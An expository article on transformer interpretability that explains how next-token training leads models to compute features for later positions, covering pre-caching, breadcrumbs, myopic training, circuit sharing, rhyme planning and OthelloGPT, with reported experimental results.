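# Features that neural networks compute for later positions, and how interpretability should treat them

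## What does it mean for a transformer to compute something for a later position?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and makes a prediction at every point in it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. Developers first train these models to predict the next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

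Although a transformer is trained to predict the next token, its internal activity at a given point in a text often concerns more than that token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reviews evidence that transformers reconstruct abstract properties of a text and carry information about tokens several places ahead. The paper's own experiments include a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and represents squares even when they have no bearing on which moves are legal next. Findings like these come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Understanding them requires knowing how information travels inside a transformer, especially from one token to another.

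### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Every token in the text occupies a position. At each position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token standing there and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream. For layer $\ell$ at position $t$ (leaving out some rescaling), the rule is

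$$r_t^{\ell} = r_t^{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_t^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_t^{\ell}$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position $t$ into probabilities for the token at position $t+1$.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that all the layers read from and write to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold many pieces of information at once. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they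 believe the vector at a position often holds information about tokens at other positions.

### How a later position reads an earlier one

Attention layers consist of several heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$ acts as a search request, and the head compares it with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$. The better the match, the larger the weight:

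$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad s \le t$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values $v_s$ using these weights and writes the result, after one more linear transformation, into the residual stream at position $t$. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, while values settle what information arrives.

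The condition $s \le t$ means that the output at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so later tokens cannot change what an earlier position has already computed. In practice, the software stores the keys and values of earlier positions and reuses them as the text grows. A later position receives only these stored keys and values from the work done at an earlier one, apart from the token chosen there, which becomes part of the text.

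The order of the layers also limits what later positions can use. Attention in layer 10 reads what earlier positions held after layer 9. A result that first appears in the output of the last layer can therefore affect only the prediction at its own position, because no later layer can carry it to another.

The induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated phrases, is a small example of information stored for later. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. At the first "Obama", a head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "Barack". At the second "Barack", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "Obama" comes next. The first head has to write the record before the second can read it, so the mechanism takes two layers of attention, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models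 with at least two. The record may do little to help predict the token right after the first "Obama". It is mainly useful at a later position, which could be hundreds of tokens away or might never occur.

An activation in the middle of the network can therefore affect the prediction at its own position, through the layers above it, and predictions at later positions, through the keys and values that attention reads. Many activations do both. A transformer computes something for a later position when the result is useful because later positions read it through attention.

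### One line of a couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

At the line break, the model has to predict only "His". It helps to represent that a new line of verse is beginning, so the next word probably has a capital letter, and that the previous sentence was about a "he", which makes "He" and "His" good openings. Predicting the last word of the line takes different information, such as that it has to rhyme with "grab it", that "rabbit" and "habit" are candidates, and that a rabbit goes well with a carrot. Hardly any of this information affects whether the line starts with "His".

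Knowing how a line of poetry will end is of little use for predicting its first word, but perhaps of some use, since a line that will end in "habit" might open a little differently from one that will end in "rabbit". Rofin and colleagues informally call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. This test is easy to apply in a toy task, where one can work out what the optimal predictor requires. Nobody can work that out for poetry, so it is harder to separate useful information from useless information there. A speculative feature is one that only later positions could use and that may never be used at all. The rhyme sound at the line break comes close to being one, because the poem might stop after its first line and leave the rhyme unused.

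The model could also wait until it reaches the last word to find a rhyme, since attention can go straight back to "grab it" and the layers above can then search for a word that rhymes with it. Preparing the rhyme in advance has an advantage, because a transformer does a fixed amount of processing per token, and work already finished at the line break leaves more layers free at the end. Either method could produce "rabbit", so the finished couplet doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside the model, where they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break.

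### The tools

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property, such as "this text is in French" or "this line should rhyme with *grab it*". Its strength at a given layer and position is the dot product of that direction with the residual stream there. Researchers also use the word for the units of the sparse dictionaries described below. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the term has no settled formal definition. For speculative features, it matters a good deal whether the definition requires causal relevance. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature to be causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it. Read strictly, this would exclude a direction that encodes the rhyme but has no effect on anything. The looser definition leaves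 causal relevance to be tested, so it is better suited to asking whether later positions use what earlier ones computed.

A probe is a small model, often just a linear map, that researchers train to read a property from activations. Probing leaves the network as it is, whereas three other methods intervene in it:

- Ablation removes a feature or component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and measures what changes in the output.
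- Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. One could run the model on a first line that ends in "light", copy the activation at the line break into the carrot poem, and see whether the rhyme changes.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to change behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) recommends it as a direct test of whether a feature influences the output or merely correlates with it.

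Researchers have to find a feature before they can intervene on it, and single neurons are a poor place to look because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector $h$ from a few directions in a large dictionary $D$, so that $h \approx Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept.

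A transcoder has a similar sparse design, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP and trace the steps of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, whose features take their input from the residual stream at a single layer but help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

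With transcoder features, one can draw an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to one chosen output token and which other features they acted through. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed when they build such a graph, so it accounts for the information that moved from one position to another, but not for why attention moved it.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

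Suppose somebody reports that a model "knows", at the line break, that the next line will end in "rabbit". The report could mean any of the following:

1. The information is decodable. A probe can read it from the activations at the line break.
2. Training put it there for later use. The model learned to compute it at this position because doing so improved predictions further on.
3. The model uses it. Changing the information changes what the model goes on to write.
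4. It is a plan. The model holds the final word in advance and chooses the words in between so that they lead to it.

Decodability is the easiest of these to establish, but it can mean little. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At the position of the 4, a probe could always correctly predict that the token three places later will be 10. But the model need not have computed anything about 10. Its residual stream at that position represents 4, which the model needs in order to output 6, and the rest of the sequence follows from 4. The probe has in effect learned to add six, which it could do from the embedding of 4, before any layer has run. We have no reason to think that training stored anything at the 4 to help predict the 10, and the model makes no choice along the way that could count as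 working towards the 10.

Ordinary text is less regular than that, but some stretches are similarly predictable. After "Once upon", anyone can guess that the word two places ahead is "time". A probe's accuracy at predicting future tokens is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline, such as how well one can guess the same tokens from the visible text alone. Hanna and Ameisen use their example to criticize earlier work that took successful decoding as proof of planning. This includes a study by Dong and colleagues, who probed models' representations of a story prompt for information about the story to come.

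To know whether training put information at a position for later use, we need to know why the model learned to compute it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching, in which the model learns to compute a feature at one position because it helps at later ones, from breadcrumbs, which are features that serve the current prediction and happen to help later ones too. A probe gives the same reading in both cases. Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, Google's language model, features that mostly affect later predictions tended to contribute less than others to a linear predictor of future tokens, so we can't assume that pre-caching is what makes those tokens decodable.

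Ablation, patching and steering test whether a model uses a feature, and both of the earlier claims can be true of a feature the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier evidence that probes detect information that models don't use. A model may also have learned to compute rhymes at line breaks because they usually help with later predictions, yet not use the rhyme it computed in a poem that breaks off early.

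Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a word that causes it to produce that word more than one token later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context into which the word fits, which they call backward planning. They give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the model would very likely have written the intervening "is" without representing "Austin", so although it uses the information, it has not planned in their sense. The couplet is a better test because the words "His hunger was like a starving" come between the line break and "rabbit", and a model planning to end the line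 with "habit" would have had to write something else.

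## Why does next-token training produce features the next token does not need?

A transformer is trained only to predict next tokens, but its training objective adds up the losses from every position in a text, and the prediction at a late position depends partly on what the model computed at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation to improve the later prediction, which can produce features that have no bearing on the next token. Such features can also arise because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions often runs at others where it does not.

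### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

At position $j$ the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss there is

$$L_j = -\log p(x_{j+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_j)$$

which is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the total, $L = \sum_j L_j$, by gradient descent. It calculates how $L$ would respond to a small change in each weight (this is the gradient) and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces $L$.

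A transformer has only one set of weights, $\theta$, but Wu and colleagues pretend for the sake of the derivation that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. A change to $\theta_i$ affects the loss at position $i$. It can also affect the loss at any later position, because attention there reads the keys and values from position $i$. It has no effect on earlier losses. If we now set all the copies equal again, the chain rule gives

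$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} L_j$$

For a text with three positions, this sum has six terms. The three with $i = j$ push the weights at each position towards a better prediction of its own next token. The other three, $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,3)$, push the weights at one position towards whatever would have improved the prediction at a later one. Wu and colleagues call these off-diagonal terms, because they lie off the diagonal in a grid of $i$ against $j$. They let training reward preparation even though each loss measures the prediction of a single next token.

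Suppose the training data contains a couplet like the one about the carrot and the rabbit. Rhyme information hardly changes the loss at the line break, but the loss just before the last word depends on the probability of "rabbit". If representing the rhyme at the line break would raise that probability, the off-diagonal term for those two positions pushes the weights towards computing that representation.

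These terms reward the model for preparing for later text, but not for steering it. During this kind of training, the next token comes from the training data regardless of what the model predicted, so the model cannot make its later task easier by favouring a convenient word now. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, draws this distinction and gives an informal version of the argument about gradients flowing through attention.

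### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The derivation shows that training can reward preparation, but not that preparation accounts for much of what later positions read. The features that help predict the current token might also be the ones later positions need. To separate these two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues asked what a model would learn without the off-diagonal terms.

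They call such a model myopic. If every position had its own weights, the definition would be simple: $\theta_i$ should minimise $L_i$ and ignore everything after it. With shared weights it takes more care. Minimising the sum of the losses over a single $\theta$ is just ordinary training, because changing $\theta$ also changes what earlier positions compute. So Wu and colleagues hold the earlier positions fixed. Weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

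$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

where $L_i$ now stands for the average loss over the data, the last argument is the set of weights at position $i$ itself, and the others are the weights at the positions before it. In words, given what the earlier positions have computed, no other choice of weights at the current position would predict its token better on average.

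Training a myopic model leaves the forward computation unchanged but blocks the gradient from each loss to the activations at earlier positions. The model can still attend to earlier positions and use the features there, but training doesn't shape those features for later use, so any that help are breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without these off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic solution if the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum. Real networks don't satisfy that assumption, so the theorem is better read as a justification of the definition than as a guarantee about practice.

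The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest loss any model can reach. A large gap means the task calls for pre-caching. A small gap shows that a network could do nearly as well without pre-caching, though a particular network might still do a lot of it.

### A task that can hardly be done without preparation

Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which preparation ought to matter a great deal. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a flag $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

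$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \end{cases}$$

The model only has to copy its input unless the flag comes up, which happens with small probability $p$ at each position. It then has to add up $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. The sum excludes $x_n$, so $\sin(10x_n)$ is never useful at position $n$. It is useful later only if the flag comes up at one of the next ten positions. The chance that it doesn't is $(1-p)^{10}$, which is about 90% for $p = 0.01$, so a model that computes the sine at every position wastes about nine in ten of those computations.

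A transformer with two layers could solve the task in two ways. In the pre-caching algorithm, layer 1 computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position, whether or not anything will need it. Attention in layer 2 then adds up the ten stored sines, which is easy because attention already forms weighted sums. In the brute-force algorithm, layer 1 does nothing useful, and layer 2 has to fetch the ten raw inputs and compute all ten sines at once. It can't add the inputs first, because the sine of a sum is not the sum of the sines, so it has to keep them separate and compute a complicated function of all ten.

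Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences to find out which algorithm training favours, then fitted linear probes to the models' activations. Before layer 1, the vector at position $n$ correlated only with $x_n$. After layer 1, it also correlated with $\sin(10x_n)$, but not with the sine of any earlier input. After layer 2, the probes also recovered the sines of the previous ten inputs. This order matches the pre-caching algorithm, and it appeared even at $p = 0.01$.

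Multiplying the input by ten makes the sine oscillate so fast that its correlation with $x_n$ is below $10^{-20}$. A linear probe can therefore recover practically nothing about the sine from the raw input, which rules out the problem with the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6.

Wu and colleagues examined single neurons and found that the ten earlier sines all lay along one direction of the final vector, which suggests that the model stores their sum there. The current sine, $\sin(10x_n)$, was still present, in a different direction. The output at position $n$ does not depend on it, and the model discards it only when converting the vector into that output. If none of the next ten positions requires a sum, removing this feature does not make the model's outputs worse.

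The myopic model, trained without the off-diagonal terms, did much worse than the ordinary model. Wu and colleagues measured the Huber loss, which resembles squared error for small mistakes and absolute error for large ones, and divided it by $p$ to allow for how rarely the sum is due. At $p = 0.01$ the ordinary model scored 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10. A model that always answers zero when the sum is due scores 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little about the sums. At $p = 0.3$ the scores were 0.003 and 1.03, and at $p = 1$ the myopic model did no better than answering zero. Its neurons showed signs of a crude version of the brute-force algorithm. A much larger second layer might make brute force workable, so the result may depend on the size of the network as well as on the task.

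Training favours computing the sine at position $n$, even though the result goes unused 90% of the time, because gradient descent responds to the average benefit over many sequences. Layer 1 has little else to do at that position except pass the input along, so computing the sine there displaces almost nothing, while lacking it when the sum is needed raises the loss substantially. Preparing for later positions helps less on natural text, at least in small models, where the myopia gap is modest.

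### When the signal is weak

The off-diagonal terms exist for any transformer that uses attention, but they can be close to zero. This happens when the model has an easier way to predict the next token correctly at the later position.

In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced a task in which a model is given a star-shaped graph, with several paths running outwards from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each node has just one continuation. A model that traced the path back from the end point before writing anything would get the first step right. But during training the model is given the correct path so far, so it can predict each later node by looking up which node follows the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was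 reading its questioner's reactions.

Once the model has learned the lookup, the losses on later tokens are tiny and produce almost no gradient. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model then has to learn the first step without help from those tokens, and it memorises the training examples. On new graphs it picks a random neighbour of the centre and follows that path to the end.

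*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) removes the shortcut by using a binary tree, where seeing the earlier nodes doesn't reveal the next one. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, on a star with two paths, but it began to work on the tree and improved with scale. Training the model to predict several future tokens at each position worked better on both tasks. So next-token training can teach a network to find a path in advance, but a shortcut at the later positions can remove most of the training signal for doing so.

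Attention provides a milder kind of shortcut. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token training does not guarantee that a transformer's final vector at each position will be a belief state, which is a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to predicting the future. A recurrent network has to compress the past into a summary because it cannot look back at the original tokens, but a transformer can. Computing the couplet's rhyme early therefore helps only if finding it late would work less well.

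Preparing for later tokens can also interfere with the current prediction, since both use the same vector and layers. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that models will trade some next-token accuracy for accuracy on later tokens, and will prepare mostly at positions where the next token is easy to predict. A commenter on the post adds that this depends on limited capacity, because a large enough network could do both fully.

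Monea, Godey and colleagues tested whether the two jobs compete in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026). They split the gradient in the same way, into a prediction part ($j = i$) and a state part ($j > i$), and built a transformer that takes an extra step after each token. The extra step makes the prediction, and the model discards that step's keys and values after a short window. The ordinary step supplies the keys and values that all later positions can read. At 1.7 billion parameters, this design lowered the validation loss from 2.458 to 2.390.

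Much of that gain seems to come from the extra computation. A control model with the same additional step, but with one set of activations for both jobs, reached 2.410, which leaves 0.020 of the 0.068 improvement for the separation itself. The separated model did better than this control at all five sizes tested, from 53 million parameters upwards, so there is probably some competition between the two jobs. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each, though Monea and colleagues repeated the one at 131 million parameters with three random seeds and found the differences statistically significant.

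### Features that come from shared weights

Splitting the gradient into present and future losses misses one way a feature can appear where it isn't needed. The derivation used separate copies of the weights, but the real network uses the same weights at every position. A change that training makes because it helps at position 50 therefore also changes what the network computes at position 5.

Rofin and colleagues include this effect by asking how the gradient relates to one particular activation, the residual stream $r_i^\ell$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. They use a stop-gradient, which lets the activation pass forward as usual but treats it as a constant when the training procedure works backwards from the loss. Write $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the loss at position $j$ with a stop-gradient on $r_i^\ell$. The difference between $\nabla L_j$ and $\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$ is then the part of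 the gradient that flows through this activation. That gives three components:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j > i} \left( \nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}} \right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The direct, pre-cached and shared components add up to the full gradient. The direct component improves the next-token prediction at position $i$ through $r_i^\ell$, and the pre-cached component improves later predictions through $r_i^\ell$. The shared component is the part of the gradient that does not pass through $r_i^\ell$. It can still change $r_i^\ell$, because the weights it adjusts also compute $r_i^\ell$. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

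The next step is to work out how much each component contributed to a given feature. Let $w$ be the direction of the feature and $\theta^*$ the weights at the end of training. Rofin and colleagues define the mismatch between the feature during training and its final form as

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \langle w, r_i^\ell(\theta) \rangle - \langle w, r_i^\ell(\theta^*) \rangle \right)^2$$

and the influence of a gradient component $G$ as

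$$I(G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta + \varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \langle \nabla_\theta R, G \rangle$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this component brought the feature closer to its final form. The component's total contribution is the sum of its influences over all training steps. Measuring it requires training the network once to obtain $\theta^*$ and the probe directions, then again with the same starting weights and data order to record the influences. This is practical only for small networks.

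The first tests of the method used two toy tasks. In each, the model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then must produce ten more according to a rule. The random tokens are unpredictable, so before the tenth position, any feature the model computes for the rule is useless for predicting the next token.

In the Majority task, the second half consists of the most frequent token from the first half, or a random mixture of the most frequent tokens if several are tied. The feature is the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, the second half consists of the token that most often followed "A", and the feature is whether the preceding token was "A". The intended solution needs two layers of attention, like an induction head. The first layer marks the positions that immediately follow an "A", and the second attends to the tokens at those positions.

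Rofin and colleagues trained networks with and without pre-caching, and with and without circuit sharing between the two halves. They removed pre-caching by myopic training, and circuit sharing by using separate weights for the first ten positions and the rest. Probes for the features during the random half did worst when both mechanisms were missing and improved when either was restored.

At the first output token, all the networks solved Majority, with the weakest averaging 0.96 accuracy. On Conditioned Majority, the ordinary networks scored 0.99 or 1.00, while the myopic ones scored 0.76, with or without shared weights. Majority does not require preparation because a single attention layer can count the tokens when the answer is due. The network still represented the leading token during the random half, and according to the influence measure, this was mostly due to circuit sharing. The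 weights that count tokens at position 10 also count them at position 4, where the count is not useful.

Sharing could not replace pre-caching in Conditioned Majority, because it only spreads features that help with the immediate prediction at some position. Knowing that the preceding token was "A" doesn't directly help predict the next token at any position. Only later positions can use it, so without pre-caching there is nothing to share. The same is true of $\sin(10x_n)$ in Wu and colleagues' task, which makes that feature an unusually clean case of pre-caching.

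The influence measure gave less consistent results for ordinary networks learning Conditioned Majority. When the two halves had separate weights, pre-caching built the feature, as expected. When they shared weights, the results showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that those networks learned a less robust shortcut instead of the intended circuit.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

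In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on lists of random legal moves, with no information about the board or the rules. It learns to predict legal moves with over 99% accuracy, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes can read the board state from the model's activations.

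The representation has gaps, however. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the wrong ones frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real boards. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to group boards that have the same legal moves, as one might expect from next-token training. This does not explain why the networks also represent squares that do not affect which moves are legal next.

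Rofin and colleagues approached this by sorting the occupied squares. If changing the colour of the disc on a square would change the set of legal next moves, the square is useful for the next token, and otherwise it is useless. They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games, probed it for the board and measured the influence of each gradient component. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

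| Component | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares with no effect on the next legal moves, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive. The combined signal is weaker than for the useful squares. This matches the probes' lower accuracy on the useless squares than on the useful ones, a difference that grew in deeper layers.

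Both indirect influences make sense in terms of the game. A disc that doesn't affect the next move may matter a few moves later, so there is some reason to track it in advance. Its square also mattered at other points in other games, and the network uses the same weights to work out that square's state each time. For squares the next move doesn't depend on, the shared influence appears to be several times larger than the pre-cached one, although their intervals just overlap. Pre-caching still seems to matter for the board as a whole. When Rofin and colleagues trained a myopic version of the network, it predicted moves less well and its activations contained much less information about the board.

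The estimates come from one training run, and to save computation they cover only the sixteen central squares at every fourth move. Results for individual squares and stages of the game were noisy. The interval for direct influence on useless squares is also wide enough to include a small positive effect, about the size of the pre-cached effect.

### A useless feature may have no later purpose

Because of circuit sharing, training doesn't necessarily produce a feature for the sake of a later token just because the feature does nothing for the next one. In the Majority task, the running count at position 4 exists because the count is useful at position 10, where the network could recompute it from the tokens. In Othello, much of the signal behind an irrelevant square comes from paths that don't pass through the square's activation.

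The rhyme features at the line break could have arisen in a similar way. Suppose a network learned to activate words that rhyme with "grab it" because this helps just before the end of a line. If the line break resembles that situation enough, the same weights might activate "rabbit" and "habit" there too. Alternatively, the off-diagonal terms might have trained the network to find rhyming candidates early. Either way, the features would be useless for predicting "His".

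The shared component is also broad because it includes pre-caching at other positions. A network might learn to compute a rhyme at line breaks because the poem usually continues, and then also compute one at the end of a poem, where nothing follows. Later use would explain why the network learned the computation, but not why it runs at the end of the poem.

A feature's origin also does not determine whether the model uses it. Once circuit sharing has produced a feature, attention can read it from later positions, and later layers may come to depend on it. Ablating the feature would then harm later predictions just as it would if the feature had been trained to serve them. In a finished model, Rofin and colleagues can only estimate the balance between the pre-cached and direct components. They compare how much an ablation changes later predictions with how much it changes the next one, and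 this ratio leaves out circuit sharing. Finding out where the feature came from requires following the gradients during training or retraining the network with one of the mechanisms removed.

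## How much do language models compute for later positions?

Training can make a transformer prepare for later positions, as it did in a sine task that Wu and colleagues designed. Training on ordinary text creates less incentive to prepare, because the features that help predict the next token often help with later tokens too. When Wu and colleagues removed the incentive, a small language model still predicted web text almost as well, but a model with the same architecture became much worse at multiplying large numbers. How much language models prepare therefore can't be summarized in a single figure.

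### Reading future tokens from one position

Some of the early evidence came from GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the tokens that the model would write two to four places later from the vector at one position. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and they tried to recover "York" from the vector at "in".

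Their best method copied the vector into a second run of the model, on an artificial prompt they had trained to draw out this information. The second run also received any tokens in between, such as "New", so the method measured what the vector adds to them. It predicted the token two places ahead correctly about 48% of the time. A bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, was right 20.1% of the time. The method worked best on vectors from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

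Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably raised the score. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. In highly predictable text, one token often determines the next few. GPT-J could hardly have predicted "New" without working out that the Garden is in New York, so "York" may be a breadcrumb, decodable at "in" only because the model needed the city's name to predict "New". But names don't explain the whole result, since accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly lower, at 44%.

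The English article is a clearer case of a next token that depends on the one after it, because choosing between "a" and "an" requires knowing the following word's first sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studied three models with one to three billion parameters. At the position where the models choose the article, they predict the coming word and use its first sound to decide. They also did this for invented words. When Kim and Lee changed the part of an invented word's embedding that encodes whether it starts with a vowel sound, the preferred article changed too. The immediate prediction needs this look-ahead, so pre-caching isn't required to explain it.

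In most text, probes can recover little about tokens more than a few positions ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. They trained linear probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead and counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, at any layer of any of the three models.

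Ma and Rui conclude that text in general does not produce the kind of representation they were looking for. But their probes may have been too weak to settle this. A probe of this design for Gemma-3-27B has about 1.4 billion weights, one for each pair of a vocabulary token and a vector entry. Ma and Rui trained each probe on 1,000 passages, which probably contained around 100,000 tokens, so most of the vocabulary must have appeared rarely or never. The probes also had to predict an exact token, so they would have missed looser information, such as the topic of the next sentence. Probes of the same design, trained on 1,000 couplets, could predict rhyme words that were about eight tokens away on average, so a model can represent a distant token in one kind of text even if the average over all text shows nothing.

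*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) worked backward from a prediction, measuring the statistical dependence between the final vector that determines the next token and earlier activations in an eight-layer transformer trained on web text. Both the most recent activations and those from earlier parts of the text were informative about that vector. But statistical dependence, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show whether training put the information there for later use.

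### Removing the incentive to prepare

Myopic training addresses this more directly, because it stops the loss at one position from shaping what earlier positions compute. Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2's smallest architecture, which has 124 million parameters. They trained four versions from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens:

| Model | What it can read from earlier positions | Loss |
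|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations that training could shape for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Activations that training shaped only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Activations of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | Nothing | 5.33 |

The difference between the first two rows is the myopia gap, 0.12. This means the probability the myopic model gave the correct token was about 11% lower, on geometric average. Compared with the last row, reading the past lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, so the myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit using breadcrumbs alone.

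The locally myopic model isolates how much preparing for later positions worsens the current prediction. It takes past activations from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, so it can use whatever that model prepared. Later positions don't use the myopic model's own activations, so these can be devoted to predicting the next token. Its advantage over the ordinary model was only 0.02.

This comparison matters because the myopia gap combines two effects. Without preparation, later predictions get worse, but current predictions may improve because the network has more capacity for them. Wu and colleagues point out that the gap could be small even if both effects are large, because they could nearly cancel. An advantage of 0.02 suggests that this isn't happening, at least in this model. Preparation that barely worsens current predictions can still be extensive, though, as it was in the sine task.

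The gap also varies with position. The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use, but quickly fell behind as the text grew longer. Both models trained on passages of only 64 tokens, so the gap might be larger with longer texts.

Monea and colleagues built a transformer that separates predicting the next token from preparing for later ones. At all five sizes, its advantage over the control with the same extra computation was about 0.02. This estimate of how much preparing for later tokens worsens next-token prediction is similar to Wu and colleagues' 0.02, though the match may be a coincidence, since the data and architecture differ. Neither experiment suggests that the effect is large.

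### Larger models

Wu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, to test whether pre-caching matters more in larger models. They took the published versions, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each one further on 10 million passages of 64 tokens, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. The gap between the two versions grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

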